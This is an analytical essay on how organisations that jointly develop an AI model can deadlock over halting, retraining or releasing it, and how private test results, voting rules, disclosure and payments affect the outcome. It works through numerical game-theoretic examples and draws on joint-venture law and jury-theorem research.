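# Deadlock and private information among co-developers of a shared AI model

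## What do co-developers of a model have to decide, and why can they deadlock?

Co-developers, or partners, are organisations that build a single AI model together. One may bring computing power and another data or researchers, and each keeps some say over what happens to the model. When they disagree about whether to stop work on it, change it or release it, they can deadlock, meaning that no action other than the default can get the consent it needs. The default is whatever happens if the partners agree on nothing, for instance that training continues or that the model stays unreleased.

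Private information makes a deadlock harder to escape. Each partner may have evidence about the model, or interests in what happens to it, that the others cannot observe. When one partner objects to a release, the others cannot tell from the objection alone whether it has seen a danger or merely stands to earn less than they do. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem mainly in business partnerships, committees and joint projects. Applying their results to AI models is an extrapolation, because a model differs from a restaurant or an oil field in ways that can matter.

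Some AI models have already been built jointly. The main collaborative example in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an open scientific collaboration called BigScience trained on a national supercomputer and released under a "Responsible AI License". Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, expect more parties to want joint control. Parties that pool datasets, computing resources or research talent may want a share of later profits, and parties with diverging interests, such as the public and a for-profit company, may each want a say in the model's development. Parties whose interests diverge are also the most likely to disagree about those decisions.

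### The three actions and the rights behind them

The partners can halt, either by ending the training or by keeping a finished model off the market. They can retrain the model to fix a fault and then release it. Or they can release it as it is, either through a hosted service or by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. The owners can later withdraw access to a hosted service, as Bluemke and colleagues point out, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

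In practice, developers have more options than these three actions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) cites a list of measures short of shutdown for a flawed model already in use: limits on who may use it, how often, with which features and for what purposes. But three actions are enough to show how a joint decision can go wrong.

Who gets to decide depends on how the partners divide the rights over the model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) separates consent to training from governance of the resulting model, which covers who may access, modify, adapt, deploy, redistribute or withdraw it. A partner that contributed data may have agreed to the training and still have no say over the release.

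Commercial agreements divide the bundle of rights further. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, draws on non-public documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. To varying degrees, the cloud companies obtained equity, a share of revenue, rights of consultation and control, exclusivity, intellectual property, and data on the models' performance. The developers obtained discounted computing power, and the agreements let both sides share training data and engineers. The cloud companies invested in developers rather than jointly owning a model with them, but the terms show how many separate kinds of influence a partner can have. A partner that supplies the computers could stop a training run by withholding them, even if the contract gives it no veto.

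### What each partner knows alone

A partner may be the only one to know its test results, the accidents its staff or customers have had with the model, its costs, what it would gain from a release, and what it would do if the partnership ended.

Test results stay private partly because they can reveal trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside reviewers of their models could publish (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers working inside the laboratories might carry secrets to rivals. But Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. The dispute concerned outside reviewers, but two co-developers that also sell competing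 products would have the same reason to be cautious with each other.

Accidents are also hard to observe. Public databases of AI incidents draw only on public sources, and Reuel and colleagues think they probably contain only some of the incidents that occur. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a consortium of data owners that agrees to take part only if the model's creator pools its information on safety and accidents. The consortium would not need this condition if developers already shared such information freely.

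Co-developers face financial questions that also arise in ordinary firms. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, note that the value of a closely held business often depends on its founders' skills, contacts and unwritten knowledge, and so may not be reflected in accounts or outside appraisals. The same is probably true of a model whose value depends on the products each partner plans to build on it.

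### A worked example

Suppose partners A and B have trained a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the two tests err independently. The partners' joint payoff is 1 if they release a safe model, −3 if they release an unsafe one, and 0 if they halt. Retraining subtracts 0.3 from the joint payoff and is always followed by release. It repairs an unsafe model with probability 0.8 and leaves a safe model safe.

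Write *p* for the probability that the model is safe, given the evidence. The expected joint values are then:

- release: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3
- retrain: *p* + (1 − *p*)(0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) − 0.3 = 0.8*p* − 0.1
- halt: 0

Releasing is best when *p* exceeds about 0.906, halting is best when *p* is below 0.125, and retraining is best in between. A pass quadruples the odds that the model is safe, and a fail divides them by four. The following table shows the results.

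| Results of the two tests | Chance of these results | *p* | Release | Retrain | Halt | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.34 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.653 | 0 | Release |
| One pass, one fail | 0.32 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0 | Retrain |
| Two fails | 0.34 | 0.059 | −2.765 | −0.053 | 0 | Halt |

The last column shows the pooled-information optimum, which is the action with the highest expected joint value if the partners combined all their evidence. A partnership that always took this action would have an expected joint value of 0.34 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.34 × 0, or about 0.356.

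A partner that sees only its own test result gains nothing from it, because it would retrain either way. After a pass, *p* is 0.8 and retraining (0.54) beats release (0.20). After a fail, *p* is 0.2 and retraining (0.06) still narrowly beats halting. The partner earns 0.30 on average, the same as with no test. The remaining 0.056 comes only from combining the two results. Partners who don't combine them can also agree on the wrong decision. If both tests pass, A and B would each propose retraining a model that they should release immediately.

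The figures are illustrative. Reuel and colleagues judge that current evaluations of AI systems lack robustness, reliability and validity, so the 80% should not be taken as a measured accuracy. The assumption that the partners' errors are independent is also generous. If both ran much the same benchmark, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second pass would be weaker evidence than the table implies.

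### Evidence, stakes and prior beliefs

Suppose for now that retraining is not an option, and that A's test passes while B's fails. Based on its own evidence, A values release at 0.20 and wants to go ahead, while B values it at −2.2 and wants to halt. Each reasons correctly from what it has seen. If they exchanged honest reports, both would arrive at *p* = 0.5 and reject release. Sharing evidence resolves a disagreement that comes only from different evidence, provided that each partner believes the other.

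Disagreements that come from different stakes are harder to resolve than those that come from different information. Suppose retraining is an option again, and both partners know that one test passed and the other failed. A would collect 0.8 of the gain from a safe release and bear 1 of the loss from an unsafe one, B would collect 0.2 and bear 2, and they would split the cost of retraining equally. Retraining is then worth 0.47 to A and −0.17 to B, so B prefers to halt, although the partners together would gain 0.30 from retraining. More discussion of the tests won't change B's mind, because neither partner has misread them. If they retrained and A paid B between 0.17 and 0.47, both would be better off than if they halted. But to find such a payment they need to know each other's figures, which partners usually keep private.

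Partners may also start from different priors, the odds they gave the model before either of them tested it. Suppose the stakes are again equal, both tests pass, and both partners know it. A started at 0.5 and is now at 0.941, so it wants to release. B started at 0.2, perhaps because it distrusts the training method, and the same two passes bring it only to 0.8, where retraining looks better. A third independent pass would bring B to 0.941, and it would then want to release too. Until then, the partners can dispute even the pooled-information optimum, because it depends on whose prior they adopt. The worked example avoids this problem by giving both partners the same prior.

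These sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart in a real negotiation. A partner with much to lose can present its objection as a safety concern, and colleagues may suspect that a sincerely optimistic partner is hiding a bad result.

### Private and interdependent values

Economists draw a related distinction between private and interdependent values. With private values, each partner's information is relevant only to what the asset is worth to that partner. For example, B could use A's forecast of profits from A's own products to bargain harder, but would learn nothing from it about what the model is worth to B. Values are interdependent when one partner's information is also relevant to what the asset is worth to the others, as with a failed safety test. After its own test passes, B estimates the joint value of release at 0.20, but learning that A's test failed lowers that estimate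 to −1.

When values are interdependent, each developer's proposals give the others evidence about what it knows. If A offers to sell its share of the model, B has to consider whether A has found a better use for its money or has seen something alarming in the test results. Landeo and Spier, reviewing the economics of dissolving partnerships, report that both Jehiel and Pauzner and Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu found an efficient outcome even harder to reach when values are interdependent. Co-developers of a model will usually have both kinds of private information, but information about safety affects the model's value to all of them, because an unsafe model can hurt them all.

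### Deadlock and its default

Landeo and Spier describe a business deadlock as a disagreement over fundamental policy that the owners cannot resolve because they lack a majority or unanimity. If there are two equal owners, either can cause a deadlock by refusing to agree. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020) reviewed 30 contracts for 50:50 joint ventures and found that almost all of them require both owners to approve a wide range of decisions, from admitting a new partner to adopting a budget.

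The result of a refusal depends on the default, which can come from engineering, law or a contract. Engineers can build the need for consent into the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes that each party hold a different part of the parameters. In its example, Alice keeps the first layer of a neural network and Bob keeps the rest. At each training step, Alice sends her layer's output to Bob, who completes the calculation and sends back the corrections she needs. If either of them stops taking part, the default is that training and use of the model both stop, unless one of them can rebuild the missing part.

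US patent law has the opposite default. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint owners* section, each co-owner of a patent may use or sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise. The rule does not cover model weights, but two partners that each held a full copy of the weights, with no contract between them, would be in much the same position in practice. Either could release the model even if the other wanted to halt.

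If the partners in a joint venture cannot agree on a new budget, their contract may keep the old one in force until they do, according to Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025). Ankura found such a clause in 30% of its sample. In a contract to develop a model, the clause would continue to fund training while the partners argued, even if the same contract required both of them to sign off on a release. The contract could therefore prolong training that the partners ought to end and hold back a model that they ought to release.

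Two simple rules for the release decision are at opposite extremes. Under a consent-to-release rule, the partners release the model only if all of them agree. Under a consent-to-halt rule, they release it unless all of them agree to halt. The first rule risks premature stopping, and the second risks inefficient continuation, which means continuing when stopping would be best given the partners' pooled information.

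In the worked example, the loss from a deadlock depends on the test results and the default. After two passes, a deadlock loses 0.765 if the default is to halt and nothing if it is to release. After two fails, it loses nothing if the default is to halt and 2.765 if it is to release. When the tests disagree, a deadlock prevents retraining, and the loss is 0.30 if the default is to halt and 1.30 if it is to release. Partners that always deadlocked would fall short of the optimum by an average of 0.356 if the default is to halt and 1.356 if it is to release. Halting is therefore the better default under the assumed harm, but the ranking would reverse if the loss from an unsafe release were smaller than the gain from a safe one.

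### Continuing the project or continuing the partnership

Co-developers have to decide whether to continue the project, which means training the model further or releasing it, and whether to continue the partnership, which means keeping joint ownership rather than separating or having one partner take over. They can do either without the other. They may shelve a model and start on the next one together, or they may separate while one of them continues with the model.

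Landeo and Spier recount a 2004 Delaware case, *Haley v. Talcott*, in which two men owned equal halves of a company that held the land under a restaurant. The company could act only by unanimous decision. After they fell out, Talcott dismissed Haley from the restaurant, and Haley tried to revoke the restaurant's lease, which he could not do without Talcott's agreement. The court dissolved the company and ordered a sale of the property at which either man could bid. This ended the partnership but preserved the restaurant's site as a going asset that one of them might end up owning outright.

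Their contract had an exit clause, but the judge found it inadequate because it would have left Haley personally liable for the company's mortgage. A partner that sold its share in a model might face a similar problem if the model later did harm and victims or regulators still traced it back to the seller. So the seller would still have an interest in whether the project continues.

An arrangement can therefore end the partners' quarrel but lead to the wrong decision about whether to release the model. Suppose both tests failed, and the more hopeful partner buys out the other and releases the model. This ends the quarrel, but the expected loss is 2.765. If both tests passed, and the partners separate and abandon the model, the quarrel also ends, but they lose 0.765 by not releasing it.

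Joint-venture lawyers sort deadlock provisions along a similar line. *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, distinguishes provisions that preserve the cooperation from those that force a partner out. The usual ones are these:

- Escalation passes the dispute up to senior managers of each partner, who negotiate again.
- A casting vote lets one person break a tie; Mondaq's *Joint ventures in the clean energy sector* suggests a chair whom the partners appoint in alternate years, or an independent director, so that neither partner gains lasting control.
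- Expert decision hands the question to an outsider, who may be a technical expert or an arbitrator, and Foot Anstey's *Joint Ventures*, a law firm's guide, advises spelling out in advance what remedies that person can order.
- A buyout transfers one partner's share to the other, for example through a buy-sell clause, under which one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at it.
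- Dissolution winds up the venture and sells or divides what it owns, which Chambers treats as a last resort.

Escalation, casting votes and expert decisions settle what happens to the project while keeping the partners together. After a buyout, the new owner decides what to do with the model. Contracts for equal ventures rely far more on methods that keep the partners together. In Ankura's sample, 80% provided for escalation and 57% for binding arbitration, but only 27% let a partner leave or end the venture over a lasting deadlock. These percentages are a rough guide, because the sample is small and Ankura sells advice on such contracts.

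Ankura also describes a way around the choice, the sole-risk provision, which it found in 12% of 50:50 ventures. This provision lets one partner pursue an investment alone while the other bears none of the costs or liabilities. It suits oil fields, where the partners can separate a new well from the rest of the venture. It would suit a disputed model release much less well, because an unsafe model could still harm a partner that had declined to take part.

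## Can they settle it by sharing their evidence and voting?

Suppose that A and B cannot retrain the model, so they must either release it or halt. Both care only about the joint payoff, which is 1 for releasing a safe model and −3 for releasing an unsafe one. Each has run its own test, and they vote once, at the same time, without talking first. Release is worthwhile when the probability that the model is safe is above 0.75. If the partners pooled their results, only two passes would meet that threshold, so their best policy would be to release after two passes and otherwise halt. Its expected payoff is 0.34 × 0.765, or 0.26.

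A partner votes sincerely if it votes as it would if it were deciding alone based on its own test, to release after a pass and to halt after a fail. Sincere voting is an equilibrium if neither partner could raise its expected payoff by voting differently while the other votes sincerely.

### When either partner can block a release

Under the consent-to-release rule, A's vote makes a difference only if B votes to release, because a vote to halt from B blocks release whatever A does. If B votes sincerely, it votes to release only when its test has passed, so A can reason as if it knew that B's test had passed. Release is then worth 0.765 if A's test also passed and −1 if it failed. In both cases A does best to follow its own test, and the same reasoning applies to B. The partners therefore release the model if and only if both tests pass, and they earn the full 0.26 without any discussion.

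The rule also has a bad equilibrium, in which both partners always vote to halt. Neither can do better by changing its vote, since a single vote for release has no effect. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls equilibria like this trivial and excludes them by assuming that people vote as if their vote were decisive. Partners that no longer trust each other might still end up in such an equilibrium.

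### When either partner can force a release

Under the consent-to-halt rule, one vote is enough to release the model. If the partners vote sincerely, they release it unless both tests fail. The expected value is then −0.06, which is worse than if they ignored both tests and halted.

Sincere voting is not an equilibrium under this rule. A's vote now matters only when B votes to halt, which under sincere voting means that B's test failed. If A's test passed, the two results cancel out, leaving the probability of safety at 0.5 and making release worth −1. A should therefore vote to halt despite its pass. But if both partners always voted to halt, a vote to halt would carry no information. A partner whose test passed would then put the probability of safety at 0.8, where release is worth 0.20, and should vote to release. If both partners use the same strategy in equilibrium, a partner whose test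 passed must therefore sometimes vote to release and sometimes vote to halt.

Let *s* be the probability that a partner whose test passed votes to halt. A partner whose test failed always votes to halt. If the model is safe, B votes to halt with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*: its test fails 20% of the time, and it votes to halt after a fraction *s* of its passes. If the model is unsafe, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2*s*. A will mix its votes only if, given its own pass and B's vote to halt, the possible gain from release equals the possible loss:

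0.8(0.2 + 0.8*s*) × 1 = 0.2(0.8 + 0.2*s*) × 3

0.16 + 0.64*s* = 0.48 + 0.12*s*

*s* = 0.32 / 0.52 ≈ 0.615

So a partner with favorable evidence votes against release more often than for it. The expected value is about 0.04, which is better than under sincere voting but barely better than halting without testing.

There is also an asymmetric equilibrium in which A always votes to halt and B follows its own test, so B's vote decides the outcome. A has no reason to change, because its vote matters only when B's test has failed, and then even a pass on A's test would not justify release. This equilibrium is worth 0.10, but it makes no use of A's test, and the partners must know in advance which of them will always vote to halt.

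| Rule and way of voting | Safe model halted | Unsafe model released | Expected joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to release, sincere | 36% | 4% | 0.26 |
| Consent to halt, sincere | 4% | 36% | −0.06 |
| Consent to halt, both mix their votes | 48% | 15% | 0.04 |
| Consent to halt, one always votes to halt | 20% | 20% | 0.10 |

When both partners mix their votes, they make both mistakes more often than under the consent-to-release rule. They are too cautious after a pass because each fears being the only one to vote for release, and they still release too many unsafe models because one vote is enough.

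### When a veto on release does harm

The consent-to-release rule does well here because an unsafe release loses three times what a safe release gains. The two figures might be reversed, so that a safe release gains 3 and an unsafe one loses 1, if the model were very useful and the partners could quickly withdraw it from a hosted service. Release would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of safety exceeds 0.25, and the best plan would be to release unless both tests fail. That plan is worth 1.26, against 1 for releasing without any tests.

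Sincere voting now achieves the optimum under the consent-to-halt rule, but not under the consent-to-release rule, which gives each partner a veto on release. Under that rule, sincere partners release only after two passes and earn 0.94. Strategic partners do slightly better, with an expected value of 1.04. A partner whose test failed knows that its vote matters only if the other votes to release, so it votes to release about 61.5% of the time.

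The veto also fails to prevent many unsafe releases. When either partner can block a release and both vote strategically, they release 48% of unsafe models, compared with 36% under the consent-to-halt rule. Each partner discounts its own bad result because it assumes the other had a good one.

With equally accurate tests and a prior of 0.5, one pass and one fail always leave the probability of safety at 0.5. The choice of rule then depends on whether an unsafe release does more harm than a safe release does good. A partnership could reasonably use different rules for different models, or for a hosted service and published weights.

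### The jury theorem

The usual argument for deciding by vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) sets out its assumptions. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

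With voters who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. Two partners get no such benefit. They agree on the right answer 64% of the time, agree on the wrong one 4%, and tie the remaining 32%. Under majority rule, a third equal partner with its own test would raise the value of the original example from 0.26 to 0.29. Sincere voting would be an equilibrium, because each vote would matter only when the other two disagreed.

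Independence is the assumption that co-developers are most likely to violate. A secret ballot keeps the voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters often share evidence, concepts and methods, so one voter's mistake makes the others' mistakes more likely. If B's test merely reproduces A's result half the time, perhaps because both draw on the same benchmark, the value of pooling the two results falls from 0.26 to 0.18. If it always does, the value falls to 0.10, the value of one test alone.

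More voters can't correct a mistake that all of them share. If a benchmark is misleading about one model in ten, even an enormous panel that relies on it will be wrong about those models. The entry presents a revised theorem that allows for such cases, in which reliability still rises with group size but levels off below 1, at a point set by how often the shared evidence is misleading.

Partners can also differ in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group can become less accurate if it adds voters who are less competent than its existing members. For example, if one partner is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 74.4% of the time. Letting the most accurate partner decide alone would work better, but the others would have to know which partner that was and trust it to decide in their interest.

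Agreement may even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when its judges are unanimous, so the best rule may be to acquit on a unanimous vote to convict and to convict when somebody dissents. The paper gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example of a court with this rule. Two co-developers that depend on the same investor, or that both need revenue by the same date, could also vote for release for reasons that have little to do with their tests. A second vote in favour may therefore add less than the calculation above assumes, though this doesn't mean that they should halt whenever they agree.

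### Why unanimity can fail in larger groups

Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked what happens if jurors vote strategically and conviction requires unanimity. In their model, each juror has a private signal of guilt or innocence and votes without sharing it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Under any other rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, the chance of a mistake goes to zero as the jury grows.

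The same problem appears in the original example when a third partner, C, joins and all three must consent to a release. Suppose C's test fails. C's vote matters only if A and B both vote to release, and if they vote sincerely, both their tests passed. Two passes and one fail leave the probability of safety at 0.8, so release has an expected payoff of 0.20 and C should vote for it. Sincere voting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though an unsafe release still loses three times as much as a safe one gains.

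With three partners the effect is small, since a partner whose test failed votes to release only about 4% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The effect grows with the number of vetoes. Ten partners with failed tests would each vote to release about 63% of the time, because a partner's veto matters only if the other nine vote in favour, which would suggest that the model is safe. Going from three partners to ten raises the share of unsafe models released from 1.3% to 2.9% and lowers the share of safe models released from 53% to 46%. If the partnership kept growing, the shares would approach 3.6% and 44%, whereas a majority vote among the same partners would almost always be right. Giving every member of a consortium a veto therefore wastes much of the members' evidence.

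*Convicting the Innocent* led to both experiments and objections. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six people made a decision like a jury's. The researchers varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But their model explained individual votes better than group decisions, which departed from its predictions. The experiment is good evidence that people vote strategically, but weaker evidence that unanimity does as much damage as the theory implies.

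*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2014) responds by accounting for mistrials and communication among jurors. A mistrial changes the incentives because a divided jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. Two co-developers could imitate this by requiring both votes for release and both votes for halting. After a split vote, they would each run a fresh, independent test and vote again. One pass and one fail leave the probability at 0.5, where it began, so the second round has the same prospects as the first. If *V* is the value of the procedure and tests are free, then *V* = 0.26 + 0.32*V*, so *V* is about 0.38. Sincere voting is an equilibrium because a split vote leads to another test, not a wrong decision. The figure excludes the cost and delay of testing and assumes that the partners can keep finding tests with independent errors.

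### The unilateralist's curse

The consent-to-halt rule is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Any one of several agents can undertake an initiative that affects everyone, and all of them care only about the common good. Each agent estimates the initiative's value, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The initiative therefore goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent approves of it, so the group acts too often even though no agent is biased.

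Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents and about 50% with four. The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder that most overestimates an object tends to win it and pay too much. It also relates to the jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to get further away.

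Bostrom and colleagues argue that a rational agent should correct for this by asking what the initiative is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest. In their example, the true value and the errors both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. Strategic voters under the consent-to-halt rule reason in the same way, asking what release is worth if the other partner has voted against it. Because their tests give only a pass or a fail, the partners can't raise a threshold, so they vote at random after a pass instead.

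The curse also works in reverse. If an initiative needs every agent to take part, any one of them can block it, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is the same problem with the sign changed, so in their two-agent example each agent should use its veto only if its estimate is below −0.54. They cite vetoes in the UN Security Council. Such a veto, like a partner's objection to a release, may reflect self-interest or a different estimate of the common good.

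However, the two errors may not be equally serious. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when an action cannot be undone. Publishing weights cannot be undone, whereas partners that wrongly halt can usually vote again later. So even if partners are equally likely to err in either direction, they have a reason to prefer a veto on release to a veto on halting, at least when waiting does them little harm.

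Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy called the "principle of conformity". Each agent should act alone, or spoil an initiative alone, less often, so that the group as a whole isn't biased. Agents can achieve this by sharing their evidence, by correcting their estimates as described above, or by deferring to a group decision even if they disagree with it. In a simulation with five agents, majority voting came close to the best possible result. Letting the tallest agent decide did nearly as well as the more complicated correction, because the result then depended on one agent's errors instead of the most extreme error in the group. In the original example of A and B, this would mean one partner always decides, which is worth 0.10.

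They also give an example of a group that paused its work while it shared its evidence. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Unlike two partners with a contract, the microbiologists had no formal veto over one another, and the moratorium lasted because they chose to respect it.

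The principle can prevent unilateral action that would be valuable, as such action has sometimes been in the past. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not favour conformity, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that other pressures may once have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. For co-developers, the direction of those pressures matters. If both partners feel commercial pressure to release, their estimates will already be too high, and a rule that lets either of them release alone will make things worse.

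### If the partners can talk

So far the partners have voted without talking first. Now suppose A and B can tell each other their test results before the vote. Economists call such statements cheap talk if making them has no direct consequences and nobody can check them.

If both partners care only about the joint payoff, cheap talk is enough. If A's test failed, A has no reason to claim a pass, because the lie could only lead to a release that A would regret. The same is true of B, so each can believe the other. They then reach the same estimate and vote the same way, earning 0.26 under either rule, or 0.356 if retraining is possible again.

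The partners may not need to reveal the evidence itself. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with the same prior cannot disagree once their updated estimates are common knowledge. If A says that it puts the probability of safety at 0.8, B can infer, without seeing A's test, that it passed. This could help when partners want to protect trade secrets or when the details are themselves dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues mention cases in which releasing information is the action in dispute, and releasing a test that shows how to misuse a model could be one. But they also question how often real people share a prior, and observe that people often still disagree after full briefings and joint discussion.

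Talking also helps more when the partners know different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a way for people to share their sources, and a group with similar sources gains little from that. Co-developers would therefore do better to split up the testing first and then compare results.

### When the partners have different stakes

Cheap talk can fail if one partner has less to lose. Suppose that each partner gains 1 from a safe release, but B loses 3 from an unsafe one and A loses only 0.8, perhaps because B runs the service and customers would hold B responsible. The joint payoffs are now 2 and −3.8. The best plan is still to release only after two passes, which is worth 0.564, and B agrees with it. But after one pass and one fail, release is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 to A, so A would go ahead, although the partners together would lose 0.90 on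 average.

Under the consent-to-release rule, A therefore has a reason to hide a fail. Its claim can change the outcome only if B's test passed, and in that case A wants the release. So A would claim a pass whatever its test found. B, knowing this, would ignore the claim and follow its own test, so the partners would release the model whenever B's test passed. The joint value would drop to 0.42, with B's share falling from 0.26 to 0.10 and A's rising from 0.304 to 0.32.

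If B could verify A's result, the consent-to-release rule would restore the optimum. Under the consent-to-halt rule, verification would move the outcome away from the optimum. Without verification, A would release if its own test passed and halt if it failed. If results could be verified, A would also release when its test failed but B's passed, and B could not stop the release.

| Rule | Nobody can check the results | Both partners can see both results |
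|---|---|---|
| Consent to release | 0.42 | 0.564 |
| Consent to halt | 0.42 | 0.276 |

Partners with different stakes therefore can't judge a disclosure clause without considering the voting rule. In this example, disclosure helps if the partner with more to lose can block a release, but does harm if the partner with less to lose can force one. A veto alone doesn't make partners candid. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought".

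### What a partner's silence reveals

Suppose that A can't fake a test result but may choose not to show it. If B knows that A has a result, B can infer a bad one from A's silence. Imagine that the test gives a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and that A wants B to think the score is as high as possible. If B took silence to mean an average score of 50, A would show every score above 50. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so A would also show every score above 25. The same reasoning repeats until A shows every score except 0. If the test gives only a pass or a fail, A would show a pass, so B can treat silence as a fail.

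A contract may therefore not need to force the partners to disclose every result. It may be enough that each partner can prove its results and the other knows they exist. The argument also requires that a partner loses little by showing a result. A partner might keep quiet about a pass to protect a trade secret, and the other partner would then be wrong to infer a failure from the silence.

The inference breaks down if A may have run no test at all. Let *q* be the probability, in B's view, that A ran one. If A ran a test and it passed, A shows the result. If A says nothing, either its test failed or it has no result. When B's own test has passed, the odds that the model is safe, given A's silence, are

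4 × (1 − 0.8*q*) / (1 − 0.2*q*)

B wants to release if these odds exceed 3, which they do if *q* is below about 0.38. So if B thinks A is unlikely to have run a test, B will consent, and A can get the model released despite a failed test by saying nothing. If *q* is higher, B will block the release. This protects B from a hidden fail, but the partners lose a worthwhile release when A really ran no test, because B would have consented on the basis of its own pass if it had known.

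A may even prefer not to test. If B knows that A has no result, B follows its own test and A earns 0.32. If A runs a test that B knows about, A effectively has to reveal the result and earns only 0.304. So a duty to disclose existing results could lead the partner with less to lose to run fewer tests. Co-developers could avoid this by agreeing in advance which tests each will run and keeping a shared log of when tests take place.

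A log would also make it harder to show only favourable results. If A ran one test, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4. If A secretly ran five independent tests and showed B only one that passed, B would be misled even though the result was genuine. That pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, since even an unsafe model would pass at least one of the five tests 67% of the time.

### Evidence that the partners would rather not share

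Partners that compete outside the partnership have another reason to keep their evidence to themselves. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies two competing firms that each train a model to predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The firms can share their models' performance on past cases, their predictions about new cases, both, or neither. The firms accept a sharing contract only if it leaves each of them at least as well off as sharing nothing would.

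If one firm is more accurate than the other, and a wrong prediction costs as much as a right one earns, the best acceptable contract is to share nothing. If they shared, both firms would follow the more accurate firm's predictions, which would only move profit from that firm to the weaker one. If the firms are equally accurate, each gains from seeing the other's predictions, so full sharing is best. Sharing only past performance can also be best, because a weaker firm may learn that its predictions add little and leave the market. These results concern rivals, not joint owners, but they suggest that the co-developer with the better tests may be less willing to share them, even if both partners know that pooling would improve the release decision.

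Other information can prevent a worthwhile agreement by becoming public. In Ginzburg's model, two factions must both approve a project that costs each of them the same amount and benefits only one. If the cost is 0.4 each and the benefit is 1, the project is worth 0.2 overall. When neither faction knows which will benefit, and each thinks its chances are even, both expect to gain 0.1 and vote in favour. Once they learn who will benefit, the faction that won't expects to lose 0.4 and blocks the project forever. Ginzburg contrasts this with committees whose members all want the same option once they know the facts, where full information leads to the best decision.

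Co-developers might therefore do better to share safety results before sales forecasts, which may show only whose products will benefit from the release. If they share the forecasts first, the partner expecting to gain 0.6 could still pay the other more than 0.4 for its vote and keep some of the gain.

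## Can payments between the partners bring out what each one knows?

When two partners have different stakes, neither can simply take the other's word, but a payment can make lying unprofitable. In the earlier case, an unsafe release cost B 3 and A only 0.8, so B ignored A's claims and the partners together earned 0.42 instead of the possible 0.564. Suppose they sign a contract before running their tests. Each will report its result, and they will release the model only if both report a pass. B will pay A 0.05 if the reports match, and A will pay B 0.05 if they differ.

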